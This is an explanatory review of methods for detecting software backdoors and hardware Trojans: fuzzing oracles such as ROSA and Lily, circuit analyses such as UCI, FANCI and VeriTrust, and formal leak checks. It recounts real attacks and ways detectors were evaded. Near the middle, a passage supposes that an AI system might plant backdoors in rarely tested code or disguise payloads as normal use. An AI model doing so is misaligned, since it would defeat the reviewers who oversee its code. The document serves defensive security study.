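Someone could apply this oracle to sudo by hand, giving sudo only wrong passwords and watching for an unusual system call. But sudo also accepts different users, commands and options, and every combination could have its own normal behaviour, so listing them all would be impractical. ROSA instead assumes that two inputs are similar if they take nearly the same path through the code.

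1. Fuzz the program briefly and keep a set of representative inputs that take different paths. For each one, record the jumps it causes and the types of system call it makes.
2. Fuzz the program again for much longer.
3. For each new input, find the representative input with the nearest path. The distance between two paths is the number of jumps that appear in one but not the other.
4. Compare the types of system call the two inputs make. If one makes a type of call that the other does not, report the new input as suspicious.
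5. Drop the report if an earlier one showed the same difference from the same representative input. This cuts the number of reports by about a factor of ten.
6. Have a person run both inputs, look at the calls that differ, and decide whether they give access that the program should have refused.

In a talk about ROSA, Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate this with a backdoor in the web server of a Belkin router. The representative inputs include an ordinary page request and an ordinary data submission, and the server only reads and writes in response to both. Later, the fuzzer requests a meaningless page address. The server again only reads and writes, so ROSA treats the input as safe. Another input requests a hidden page and includes a command. Its path is closest to that of the ordinary page request, but the server also creates a new process and runs a program in it. ROSA reports the difference,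 and a person checking the report finds that the server has started a command shell without requiring a login.

If step 1 is too short, ROSA misses some of the program's normal behaviour and later reports it as suspicious, but if it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and record it as normal. Kokkonis and colleagues tried lengths from 30 seconds to 20 minutes and chose one minute. Even with the least successful setting, 72 per cent of runs found the backdoor. With one minute, inputs that triggered the backdoor got into the representative set in about 6 per cent of runs, but this never prevented ROSA from finding it, because other inputs that triggered it still stood out.

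ROSA thus depends on the trigger being rare, because a rare trigger keeps the backdoor out of the sample of normal behaviour. A backdoor that almost any input could activate would probably be in that sample from the start. Chip testers get no such benefit from a rare trigger, which only makes their work harder.

### What ROSA found

ROSARUM, the benchmark that Kokkonis and colleagues built to test ROSA, also shows how few real backdoors are available for testing. They followed up 15 reports of real backdoors. They could not obtain samples for four of them, and could not get two others to run on a modern system. One more turned out not to be a backdoor, and they excluded the xz backdoor because no fuzzer could trigger it in reasonable time. This left seven, four from routers and three from attacks on the open-source programs PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. ROSARUM also includes ten synthetic backdoors,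 the sudo example and nine that a researcher outside the ROSA team planted in widely used software. One of these nine deletes the user's home directory when a database query contains a secret keyword. The team ran ROSA on the nine without knowing how they worked.

ROSA had ten eight-hour runs on each of the 17 backdoors, plus ten more on the Belkin one with different seeds, making 180 in all. It found the backdoor in 156 runs (87 per cent), after an hour and a half on average. Every run succeeded for 11 of the backdoors. The Belkin backdoor was the hardest. ROSA missed it in all ten runs with standard seeds for web servers, but found it in seven out of ten with seeds that concentrated on page addresses, a likely place to hide a trigger. The claim that ROSA can find all 17 therefore depends on a tester choosing suitable seeds for the Belkin one.

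The fuzzer did not trigger the backdoor in any of the 24 failed runs. The oracle detected the backdoor every time the fuzzer triggered one. The table compares these results with MERO's average for Trojans with four-net triggers.

| Test | Never activated | Activated but missed | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERO, share of Trojans | 6.5% | 10.7% | 82.8% |
| ROSA, share of runs | 13.3% | 0% | 86.7% |

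The percentages are not directly comparable, because one row counts different Trojans and the other counts repeated attempts on a few backdoors. Still, the payloads are a likely reason the kinds of failure differ. Chakraborty and colleagues' Trojans each corrupted one randomly chosen net, and the error often disappeared before it reached an output. The ROSARUM payloads run commands, read files or take over accounts, and Kokkonis and colleagues say that all of them change the program's system calls. The zero in ROSA's row is good evidence that the oracle works on payloads of this kind, but the benchmark has no payloads that leave system calls unchanged, on which the oracle could have failed.

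ROSA also produces false alarms. A person has to examine an average of about seven inputs per run, or 26 for the database program SQLite, and each takes about two minutes. Many reports of real backdoors are easy to judge. For the ProFTPD backdoor, the extra system calls switched the process to the root account and started a shell, which a file server has no reason to do. Stringer, a tool that searches programs for suspicious strings, found four of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check.

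### Comparing a new version with the old one

A search that takes hours and ends with manual checks is reasonable before a company installs a router in large numbers, but too slow for an open-source project that changes every day. However, attackers often add backdoors to programs that people already use, so an earlier version without the backdoor usually exists. All three attacks in ROSARUM were of this kind.

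According to CERT-Renater's *ProFTPD Compromise Report* (2010), attackers broke into ProFTPD's main distribution server on 28 November 2010 and replaced the source code of the current release with a version that gave root access to people who had not logged in. The project learned of the change on 1 December. In 2011, attackers replaced a release of vsFTPd, another file server, with one that opened a shell if the username contained a smiley. Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* quotes the program's author, Chris Evans, as saying there was "no obfuscation".

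The attack on the programming language PHP went through the project's own repository. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) describes two changes that an attacker submitted under the names of well-known PHP developers and labelled as typo fixes. The changes made a PHP web server run any code sent in a misspelt version of a standard web header. One developer removed the backdoor about five hours after it appeared. The attacker put it back, and another developer removed it, so it never reached a release.

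*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for such backdoors automatically. It can check each commit (a recorded change to the source code) or compare a new release with the previous one. Many projects already run automatic tests on every commit and allow about ten minutes for fuzzing, so Lily has to finish within that time.

Lily first runs the new version on inputs saved from fuzzing earlier versions. It records the set of system-call types that each input produces and treats these sets as the new version's normal behaviour. Lily then fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. If an input produces a set that matches none of the normal ones, Lily runs the same input on the old version and raises an alarm only if the old version does not produce that set.

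Either condition alone would cause far too many false alarms. When Lily checked only for behaviour that was absent from the old version, it raised false alarms in 10 per cent of runs on harmless commits and 58 per cent of runs on harmless releases. When it checked only for unusual behaviour, the figures were 14 and 20 per cent. Programs often gain new functions and often do unusual things, but in these tests harmless changes seldom made them do something both new and unusual.

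The experiments used the 13 open-source programs in ROSARUM, with 20 runs on each version.

| Version under test | Backdoor detected | False alarm on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 233 of 260 runs (90%) | 17 of 8,640 runs (0.2%) |
| Releases | 828 of 1,000 runs (83%) | 43 of 1,000 runs (4.3%) |

Lily caught every backdoored version at least once in 20 runs, but a project that runs Lily once per commit has only one chance to catch a backdoor before accepting the change. When Kokkonis and colleagues recreated the PHP attack, Lily detected the malicious commit in 16 of 20 runs, so a single run would have had about an 80 per cent chance of catching it.

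Lily raised few false alarms, and 40 of the 43 on releases came from two versions of the audio library libsndfile. Those versions set off an alarm in every run, so repeating the test would not have cleared them. On commits, a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent means about 20 false alarms for every 10,000 commits. Most projects may never receive a backdoor, in which case most alarms would be false even at this low rate. This is tolerable because Lily also points to the lines that caused the alarm. For the vsFTPd attack, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

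### Code that the fuzzer never runs

A fuzzer has to reach the code that checks for a trigger before it can satisfy the trigger, and most of a program's code may not run on any given input. Chips do not have this problem in the same form, because every net in a circuit carries a value during every test.

Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much of the changed code Lily's fuzzing reached in 337 commits from 12 projects. On average, it reached about 32 per cent of the changed lines, with some commits fully covered and others barely covered. The main cause of low coverage was the harness, a small program that developers write to pass the fuzzer's inputs to part of their software. Some harnesses left out the components that had changed, and others were early versions that reached little of the code.

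The detection rate on backdoored commits could reach 90 per cent with 32 per cent coverage only because the planted backdoors were in code that the harnesses could reach. That rate is therefore not a reliable estimate for backdoors placed anywhere in a commit. The release experiments show the effect of poor harnesses more directly. Lily detected the backdoor in only about 40 per cent of runs for ProFTPD, libsndfile and the image library libpng, whose older releases had less developed harnesses.

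This gap is easier to close than most. With modern harnesses, Kokkonis and colleagues usually covered almost all of the changed code. Many projects also publish reports of which lines their fuzzing reaches, so new code that no test can reach may attract attention. The researchers suggest this may be why the attackers behind the xz backdoor disabled the project's automatic fuzzing.

### Payloads that look like normal use

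ROSA and Lily both compare the types of system call a program makes and ignore details such as which file it opens or what data it sends. Kokkonis and colleagues acknowledge that a payload could in principle escape Lily if it always used the same set of call types as some normal behaviour. They argue that this is hard to achieve because even a small change in what a program does tends to add or remove a type of call. Some backdoors in their tests used only types of call that the program already made, and Lily still detected them because the combination was unusual.

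The argument is convincing for payloads that start a shell inside a file server, but less so for those that bypass a login, because the attacker may then do exactly what an authorised user does. Lily detected the sudo backdoor in all 100 runs, but sudo runs the same command after the secret password as after the correct one. If the saved inputs had included a successful login, its calls might have matched those made through the backdoor.

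A payload can also work without making any system call of its own. Wysopal and Eng reproduce the code from the 2003 attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The attempt added a single condition: if a program called a certain kernel function with an unusual pair of options, the code set that program's user number to zero, the number for root. The payload changed only one value in memory, and any harm would have come later, through calls that root is allowed to make. The example illustrates how little a payload may need to do when triggered, though it is not a case that ROSA and Lily failed to detect, since they were not designed for kernels.

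The record of normal behaviour is another possible weakness. Kokkonis and colleagues tested the case where an attacker gets 100 inputs that trigger the backdoor into Lily's saved set. Detection fell from 90 to 54 per cent for commits and from 83 to 46 per cent for releases. A stricter mode, which discards saved inputs that behave differently in the old and new versions, restored the original detection rates. But it raised false alarms to about 3 per cent on commits and 18 per cent on releases, so they recommend using it only for occasional checks.

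### The xz backdoor and a trigger that only its author could use

xz is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In early 2024, two of its releases contained a backdoor that affected sshd, the program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. sshd does not use xz directly, but several Linux distributions had modified it in a way that caused it to load the xz library. The backdoor then replaced one of the functions that sshd uses to check login keys.

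The attacker could send a command hidden inside a login key. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, the backdoor ran the command only if it was signed with the attacker's private key. The signature also covered a value derived from the server's key, so nobody could record a command sent to one server and reuse it on another. In a preliminary analysis passed on by Patrakov (2024), Filippo Valsorda reported that sshd carried on as normal if the signature was wrong, and concluded that nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network.

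The feedback that makes fuzzing effective does not help with a signature check, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one. A tester who can read the whole program cannot get past the check either. Someone who finds the string "let_me_in" in sudo's code can type it in, and someone with a full description of an infected chip can often use a solver to find an input that activates the Trojan. But the xz code contained only the public key, which is enough to check a signature but not to create one. The trigger was secret as well as rare, so nobody but the attacker could activate it, even knowing exactly how it worked. Kokkonis and colleagues left xz out of their benchmark for this reason, so ROSA's success rate covers only triggers that a fuzzer has some chance of satisfying.

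Freund discovered the backdoor without activating its payload. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing that logins were using too much processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.299 seconds now took 0.807. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, had also reported errors. The injected code that prepared the backdoor caused both symptoms. It was slow because it searched through tables in memory for the functions it needed whenever sshd started under the right conditions. The payload required the signature, but this preparation ran without it, so anyone could measure its side effects.

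Even so, the attack nearly went unnoticed. The preparation ran only if certain environment settings were present and others were absent, and when Freund first started sshd by hand, the delay did not appear. Valsorda thought the discovery happened by chance. A more systematic check might have caught the attack earlier, when the developers built the software. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) reports one such check, a tool that flagged the infected version because the compiler step read two files from a folder meant only for tests.

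### Which gaps carry over from chips

The finding that rare triggers are hard to activate applies only partly to software backdoors. It holds for triggers that depend on a signature or a hash, but much less for a fixed password or command that a fuzzer can match piece by piece. A trigger's rarity matters less than whether a partly correct input has an effect the fuzzer can detect.

A trigger can also depend on something other than the current input. On chips, adding a counter to a trigger made it considerably harder for random tests to activate. A program's trigger could depend on the date, on earlier events or, as with the preparation code in xz, on the environment it runs in. All 17 backdoors in ROSARUM respond to a value in the program's ordinary input, such as a web request, a username or the contents of an image file. Neither ROSA's results nor Lily's show how well fuzzing would find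 backdoors with these other kinds of trigger.

The gap in detecting always-on Trojans carries over more fully to these tools. ROSA compares a program's behaviour on different inputs, so a payload that acts on every input produces no difference to report. Lily also uses an older version of the program, but it bases its model of normal behaviour on the new version so that legitimate new functions don't raise alarms. That model would therefore include a payload that runs every time. Both tools would probably miss a weakened random number generator for the further reason that it can produce poor keys with exactly the same system calls as before.

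People planted all of the backdoors in these experiments. Router manufacturers and attackers were responsible for the seven real ones, and researchers wrote the other ten, mostly with payloads that run commands or damage files. The experiments therefore don't measure how often these tools detect backdoors written by an AI system. An AI system might choose similar triggers and payloads, and the figures would then be a reasonable guide. But it might also favour places that harnesses seldom reach or payloads that resemble normal use, where these tools are weakest.

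## Searching designs and source code for triggers

Chip tests and fuzzers have to satisfy a trigger before they can find what it activates, but someone who has the chip's design or the program's code can look for the trigger itself. A circuit that responds to a rare event needs gates that recognise it, and those gates seldom affect anything else the circuit does. Three methods published between 2010 and 2013 use this to pick out suspicious parts of a chip design without activating the Trojan. They don't need a trusted reference, so a buyer can use them to check a block of circuitry from an outside supplier.

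### Circuitry that made no difference during testing

Before a chip goes to the foundry, engineers simulate the design and test whether it meets its specification. A Trojan that activated during these tests would probably produce a wrong result, so an attacker tries to keep it inactive throughout. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced unused circuit identification (UCI), which flags parts of a design that never affected the test results.

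Hicks and colleagues show that tests can run every line of a malicious circuit without producing its harmful output, so a search for lines of design code that the tests never ran could miss the circuit. UCI therefore compares signals. It lists every pair in which data flows from one signal to the other, runs the tests, and removes a pair as soon as its two signals differ. The signals in each remaining pair were equal in every test, so a plain wire could have replaced the circuitry between them without changing any test result.

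The example in the UCI paper is a small circuit with two data inputs, Good and Attack, and two control bits. The circuit outputs Attack if both control bits are 1, and Good otherwise. UCI has eight pairs of signals to check, including pairs with internal signals. Tests with the control bits at 00, 01 and 10 eliminate seven of them, leaving only the pair of Good and the output. UCI flags the circuitry between those two signals, which is where the attack is.

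Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on three attacks they had added to the Leon3 processor, and it flagged all three. More thorough tests led to fewer false alarms. Each design started with about 3,050 pairs. The processor's own test suite left 102 harmless pairs on the list, and adding the official tests for its instruction set reduced the number to 86. Five more tests, which the researchers wrote to fill gaps, reduced it to 38. Many of the remaining pairs involved interaction between ordinary programs and the operating system, which the tests may have covered poorly.

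The researchers' wider system, BlueChip, removes all the flagged circuitry automatically, so no engineer has to judge these 38 pairs. If the finished chip reaches a state where the missing circuitry would have mattered, software takes over and works out the correct result. BlueChip stopped all three attacks, although the processor could not continue normally after one of them. Even with the false alarms, programs ran less than 2 per cent slower on average.

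### How much one wire can affect another

UCI's results depend on the quality of the verification tests, and the people who write them could be working with the attacker. FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), which a team at Columbia University published in 2013, uses only the circuit's logic. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) defines its basic measure, the control value of one wire on another, as the share of all possible input combinations in which changing the first wire would change the second.

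In an AND gate with *n* inputs, changing one input changes the output only if the other *n* − 1 inputs are all 1. This is true for one of their 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, so each input has a control value of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

| Inputs to the gate | Control value of each input | Chance that random inputs make the gate output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 | 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625 |
| 32 | 2⁻³¹ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻³² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

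For this gate, the control value is always twice the chance of activation. If an attacker uses the 32-input gate as a trigger, random tests will activate it on average about once in 4.3 billion tries. But its inputs have control values about 270 million times lower than those of the four-input gate, which makes them easy for FANCI to detect.

FANCI can't check every combination for a gate with dozens of inputs, so it takes a sample. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a 2015 article by FANCI's developers, gives 10,000 combinations as an example. For the 32-input gate, a sample of this size would almost certainly include no case in which the chosen input mattered, so FANCI would record a control value of zero. The true value is slightly above zero, but the wire still stands out. FANCI then combines the control values of all the inputs that affect a wire, for instance as a mean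 or median, and flags the wire if the result is unusually low. It can also use triviality, which measures how close a wire is to always carrying the same value.

The method can also find triggers that wait for a certain time, such as a 40-bit counter that activates the Trojan when it reaches its final value. At a billion counts a second, that takes about 18 minutes. The developers' article describes verification tests of around 10 million clock cycles, or a hundredth of a second at that speed, which is too short to activate the Trojan. But the circuit must contain logic that detects the final value, and each of the counter's 40 wires has a control value of roughly one in a trillion over that logic.

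FANCI's developers tested it on backdoors from Trust-Hub, a public collection of Trojans, and it flagged at least one wire in each. They also report that the false-alarm rate fell as designs grew, because larger designs tend to handle wider data without using more complicated logic.

FANCI was tested under harder conditions in a 2013 contest, where research groups from several continents created designs with hidden backdoors, knowing that the defenders would use it. The defenders had about three days to process the entries and spent about an hour examining each by hand. FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor but only a few of those that were frequently active. This is consistent with how it works, since a trigger that fires often can have ordinary control values. In one of the harder entries, the defenders could easily tell from the list of gates that someone had tampered with the design, but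 they had trouble working out what the payload was.

Waksman and colleagues conclude that chip designers should combine FANCI with verification tests, which are good at exposing frequently active backdoors. The combination would still miss an always-on Trojan that has ordinary-looking logic and leaves every output correct.

### Inputs that the normal function does not need

*VeriTrust* goes back to using verification tests but looks for a different sign of a Trojan. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2013) note that nearly all published Trojans add a malicious function to a circuit and leave its normal function intact. They prove that such a Trojan must use at least one input that the normal function doesn't need.

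Suppose a circuit should output 1 when *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 1. Writing AND as a product and OR as a sum, an infected version might compute

*f* = *d*₁*d*₂ + *t*₁*t*₂*d*₂

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the trigger inputs. If the tests never set both to 1, the second term is never active. VeriTrust records which terms were active during testing and treats the others as free to take any value. Dropping the second term leaves *f* = *d*₁*d*₂, which contains neither *t*₁ nor *t*₂, so VeriTrust flags *f* as a signal that a Trojan may affect. It raises a false alarm when the tests miss part of the normal function, because a legitimate input can then look unnecessary too.

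Zhang and colleagues put 33 Trojans into a design built around the OpenRISC processor and ran the 17 tests supplied with it. VeriTrust flagged all 33. UCI missed four of the nine Trojans inserted at gate level and some of the 24 written in design code. The researchers had rewritten some of those 24 to get past the older methods, which made the comparison harder for UCI. VeriTrust's final list of suspects was shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude. Its monitoring made the tests take about 35 per cent longer.

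### Trojans designed to escape these methods

*Defeating UCI* (2011), by a team that included Hicks, presented malicious circuits that UCI did not flag. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (Yasaei, Chen and colleagues, 2022), FANCI could detect those circuits, but new Trojans then defeated it too.

Three of VeriTrust's developers, Zhang, Yuan and Xu, created those new Trojans for *DeTrust* (2014). They redesigned the triggers of existing Trojans to look like normal logic and left the payloads unchanged. They then put ten of the redesigned Trojans into the OpenRISC processor and ran 12 verification tests. None of the Trojans activated, and neither UCI nor VeriTrust flagged any of them. A year earlier, the VeriTrust paper had said that its method was guaranteed to detect Trojans of this general type.

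FANCI also missed the redesigned Trojan in each of five circuits at the threshold its developers had suggested. Raising the threshold far enough to catch the Trojan produced false alarms on 31 to 44 per cent of the wires. An engineer would then have to examine much of the design by hand, which FANCI is meant to avoid.

Zhang, Yuan and Xu suggest extending FANCI and VeriTrust to follow signals through the circuit's memory elements over several clock cycles. This would expose some of the new triggers, but computation grows exponentially and harmless logic also starts to look suspicious. They consider it more practical to protect the most important parts of a chip, such as the module that handles encryption. Engineers would first trace which circuitry can affect that module and then run the extended checks only on that circuitry. They considered it an open question how to do this security analysis.

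DeTrust shows that a design can pass one of these tools and still contain a Trojan. The tools remain useful, because an attacker now has to avoid both activation during testing and detection by structural analysis.

### Detectors trained on known Trojans

Researchers have also trained machine-learning models on labelled examples to recognise Trojans. Yasaei and colleagues developed a detector that represents a design as a graph of how data flows through it. It identified 97 per cent of infected designs from their design code and 84 per cent from their gates. But it only classifies the design as a whole, so someone still has to find the Trojan.

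Other detectors judge each gate separately. Whitten and colleagues trained several on 30 Trust-Hub circuits, describing each gate by five measurements, such as the number of inputs to the logic just before it and its distance from the chip's outputs. They tested the detectors on 11,392 gates, about 72 of which belonged to Trojans. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Detector | Trojan gates found | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
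|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, rebuilt for comparison | 51 of 72 | 399 | 11% |
| Random forest | 38 of 72 | 27 | 58% |
| XGBoost | 50 of 72 | 54 | 48% |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, found almost as many Trojan gates as the earlier method with about a seventh of the false alarms. At its false-alarm rate, a design with a million gates would still produce about 4,700 false alarms. The researchers divided the gates into training and test sets at random, so gates from the same Trojan could be in both sets. This probably made the task easier than checking an unfamiliar design.

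A detector called SALTY (2025) has much better reported accuracy. According to Whitten and colleagues, it correctly identified 98.47 per cent of Trojan gates and 98.14 per cent of harmless ones, in tests on families of circuits left out of its training. But their data has 158 harmless gates for every Trojan gate, so an error rate of 1.86 per cent on harmless gates gives about three false alarms for each Trojan gate correctly flagged. Checking about four gates to find one that belongs to a Trojan is still manageable for an engineer if the design is small.

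Whitten and colleagues score each gate only as Trojan or harmless, so these results do not include separate detection rates for trigger gates and payload gates. One sign of a Trojan in their analysis is many inputs converging close to an output, which they associate with triggers. A payload may be a single gate that inverts a signal, with little around it that looks suspicious except the attached trigger. The models may therefore be better at finding triggers than payloads, but the published scores do not show whether they are.

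FANCI's developers come closer to separating triggers from payloads, although their accounts conflict. The 2015 article says that the mean and median tend to highlight payload wires and that triviality more often highlights trigger wires. Waksman and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that the mean usually helps to find triggers and triviality helps to find payloads. Their example of a 40-bit counter fits the article's version better. FANCI's developers count a backdoor as found if the tool flags any one of its wires, and Zhang and colleagues similarly accept any part of a trigger or payload for VeriTrust, so perfect scores do not show that either tool finds both parts.

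### Looking for triggers in programs

A tool that reads sudo's code can likewise find the comparison with "let_me_in" without guessing the password. In principle, the same approach works for a trigger that requires a signature, like the one in xz, because the program must contain the code that checks the signature. That code may be hidden, however, or look like an ordinary security check.

Stringer, a tool that Thomas helped to develop, searches compiled programs for comparisons with fixed data. It gives more weight to a comparison if a match leads to functions that the program doesn't otherwise use. This is a sensible way to look for a hidden command, which may well do something that no documented command does. Stringer is faster than ROSA, but in tests by Kokkonis and colleagues it missed 13 of the 17 ROSARUM backdoors and produced 44 times as many false alarms as ROSA.

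The sudo backdoor shows a weakness in this approach. When someone enters the secret password, sudo runs the same code as it does for a correct one. The comparison that checks for the secret password gives the attacker a great deal of power but doesn't lead to any unique function, so a tool that ranks comparisons this way could easily put it near the bottom of the list.

TriggerScope, which Fratantonio and colleagues presented in 2016, looks for hidden triggers in Android apps. It examines conditions that depend on the time, the phone's location or the content of text messages, and raises an alarm if a suspiciously narrow condition controls a sensitive operation. Its developers reported false alarms on fewer than one in 200 harmless apps.

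Samhi and Bartel later built their own version of TriggerScope and ran it on more than 500,000 apps. They could get a similarly low false-alarm rate, about 0.3 per cent, but one way to do so was to remove 90 per cent of the functions that the tool treated as sensitive. The tool would then miss a backdoor that used only the removed functions. They concluded that the method was not a realistic way to detect every hidden trigger in a large collection of apps, though it could help an analyst find malicious code faster.

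### Why rare code is normal in software

Programs contain many branches that seldom run. Some deal with a full disk or a broken connection, some print extra information for developers, and others read file formats that hardly anyone uses now. A search for rarely used code will find all of these along with any backdoor.

FANCI's measure, which treats lower control values as more suspicious, can rate a harmless comparison as more suspicious than a backdoor. A backdoor that checks for the string "let_me_in" compares nine characters, or 72 bits. If we treat the comparison as a large AND gate, each bit has a control value of 2⁻⁷¹. A web server may also compare part of a request with "Content-Length", a standard header name. That comparison involves 14 characters, or 112 bits, so each bit has a control value of 2⁻¹¹¹, which is about a trillion times lower.

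Measuring rarity in actual use would solve the problem for the web header, because many requests include it. But it wouldn't help with error handling or support for old formats, which tests may never reach. A method that flagged every line the tests missed would have flagged about two-thirds of the changed lines in the experiments with Lily. On the Leon3 processor, UCI's false alarms were little more than 1 per cent of the pairs it started with.

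Pairs of signals and lines of code are not directly comparable, and better fuzzing harnesses would narrow the gap. But chip designs also tend to get more testing. FANCI's developers point out that bugs are often more expensive to fix in hardware after release, and that reputable chip companies often have validation teams much larger than their design teams. Thorough tests leave less legitimate circuitry untested, so a Trojan has less to hide among.

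An attacker can also make a backdoor look like routine code. The backdoor that someone tried to insert into the Linux kernel in 2003 looked like a check for an invalid combination of options. Such checks are common in the kernel and most rarely find anything wrong, so only the effect of this one was suspicious.

A rarely executed branch can give access to powerful functions for an innocent reason. It may be a forgotten debugging command or a documented emergency login. A reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do to tell these from a backdoor.

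### When a rarer trigger is easier to find

Rare triggers are hard to find with tests that try to activate them, but they aren't necessarily hard to find by searching the design. If the trigger is a simple AND gate, adding inputs makes it less likely to fire during a test but easier to find by analysis, because the extra inputs lower the control values that FANCI checks.

This advantage is limited, since the Trojans in DeTrust had rare triggers that looked like normal logic. Looking for payloads separately may also be worthwhile. The Trojans' designers had changed only the triggers, so a method that could recognise the original payloads might still have worked.

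Conditions that could be triggers are easy to find in a program, because every comparison appears in the code, but it is hard to decide which ones are suspicious. Stringer and TriggerScope both try to do this by examining what happens when a condition is met, so even tools that start with the trigger depend on recognising a suspicious payload.

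## Starting from the payload: checking for forbidden effects

Stringer and TriggerScope start from a condition and look at what it leads to. A search can also start from the harm. An engineer specifies something the chip or program must never do, such as reveal a secret key, and a tool checks whether any input could make it happen. The engineer doesn't have to guess the trigger, because the tool analyzes all inputs together, and the rule also applies to a payload that has no trigger. But the tool can only check rules that somebody has thought to write down.

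### A key that must never leave the chip

An encryption circuit takes a message and a secret key and outputs the scrambled message, or ciphertext. AES-T1100, an infected AES circuit in the Trust-Hub collection, has a trigger that fires after four particular messages arrive in the right order. Its payload then leaks the key through a hidden channel. AES works on 128-bit blocks, so four random blocks would match the trigger about once in 10¹⁵⁴ attempts.

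Random testing will never activate this Trojan, but bounded model checking can find it. The method works as follows.

1. Write the forbidden event as a logical condition, for instance that an output reproduces a bit of the key.
2. Make one copy of the circuit's logic for each clock cycle to be checked, and connect the memory at the end of each copy to the start of the next.
3. Ask a satisfiability solver for a sequence of inputs that makes the condition true in any of the copies.
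4. If the solver finds such a sequence, it contains the trigger. If the solver establishes that there is none, the rule holds for every possible sequence of that length.

In *Detecting malicious modifications of data in third-party intellectual property cores* (2015), Rajendran, Vedula and Karri proposed checks of this kind for purchased blocks that might corrupt critical data such as a key. In *Formal Security Verification of Third Party Intellectual Property Cores for Information Leakage* (2016), Rajendran, Dhandayuthapany and colleagues looked for leaks instead and tested their method on Trust-Hub Trojans.

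In *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018), Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues applied the leak check to AES-T1100 with a commercial tool, which easily detected the Trojan and showed what triggered it. They then made the Trojan wait about a million clock cycles after the fourth message, and the tool missed it. At a billion cycles a second, this delay lasts a thousandth of a second. Rajendran and colleagues had suggested resetting the circuit before it exceeds the number of cycles checked, but Nahiyan and colleagues showed that a Trojan can survive a reset.

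A model checker covers every possible input, but for far fewer cycles than ordinary simulation. The verification tests that FANCI's developers describe run for about 10 million cycles, ten times as long as this delay, but they try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Checking enough cycles would solve this problem. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (2021) relates the risk of missing a Trojan to the circuit's diameter, the number of steps needed to get to any state the circuit can reach. A check that covers at least that many steps includes every reachable state. But one 20-bit counter is enough to raise the diameter to about a million.

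Nahiyan and colleagues also argue that the leak check would raise many false alarms, because an output can match a key bit by coincidence. To demonstrate this, they asked the tool to confirm that two unconnected wires were never equal or opposite, and it reported a leak. This is weak evidence because any two bits are either equal or opposite, so the tool would have reported a leak for any pair of wires.

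### Following the key through the circuit

Information-flow tracking checks whether the key influences a signal, so a coincidental match between their values doesn't matter. The tool labels each bit of the key and works out which other signals pick up the label as data moves through the circuit.

A crude version labels a gate's output whenever any of its inputs has a label. Suppose an AND gate combines a key bit with an ordinary signal, *b*. When *b* = 0, the gate outputs 0 whatever the key bit is, so the output reveals nothing about the key. A more precise version labels the output only when *b* = 1, which avoids a false alarm but makes the analysis more complex. Maragkou and Jantsch (2023), in *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans*, note that engineers still have to resolve the remaining false alarms by hand.

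*Checking security path with formal verification tool* reports that STMicroelectronics wanted to confirm that the keys for decrypting cable and satellite television could not reach an external interface of its set-top-box chip.

For an encryption circuit, the rule needs careful wording, because the ciphertext has to depend on the key.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The key affects no output | Every working encryption circuit breaks the rule |
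| The key affects no output except the ciphertext | A Trojan that sends the key out in place of the ciphertext passes |
| The key affects only circuitry that feeds the ciphertext, and takes no shortcut to it | The check can catch that Trojan, and also one that copies the key into a separate register |

Two Trust-Hub Trojans put the key in the register and leak it through the chip's power consumption. When Nahiyan and colleagues tried a commercial flow-tracking tool, it missed both Trojans. The tool's user has to name the signals that the key must not reach, and a buyer who doesn't know the design would have no reason to name that register.

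Their own method uses the third rule and borrows a technique from factory testing. It treats a key bit as a stuck net and uses ATPG software to find where in the circuit the defect would be noticeable. The key can influence each of those places. The method then flags any memory element that the key reaches but which does not feed the ciphertext, and any path to the ciphertext that passes through far fewer gates than real encryption would need.

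Nahiyan and colleagues report that the method found the leak in each of twelve infected encryption circuits, taking from under two seconds to about six minutes. In AES-T1100, the key could reach 42 places, 16 of which belonged to the Trojan. The version with the million-cycle delay gave the same result in almost the same time, probably because the software can set the circuit's memory directly instead of waiting for the counter.

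Four of the twelve Trojans were always on. They leak the key through circuitry separate from the encryption logic, so the ciphertext can still be correct. *Design for Assurance* (2023) leaves always-on Trojans out of its threat model on the grounds that routine testing should expose them, but all four would pass a test that only compared ciphertexts. Starting from the payload can therefore catch some Trojans that tests for rare triggers miss.

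### Looking for a way around the login

*Firmalice* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2015) took a similar approach to firmware, the software built into devices such as printers and cameras. The tool starts from what Thomas and Francillon call the privileged state and looks for a way to reach it without a proper login.

The user must supply a security policy that defines what counts as privileged on the device. In the paper's example, the policy is that the program must not show the prompt "Command:" to anyone who has not logged in. Firmalice finds the code that prints the prompt and keeps only the code that affects whether the program reaches it. It then analyses that code by symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions they must satisfy.

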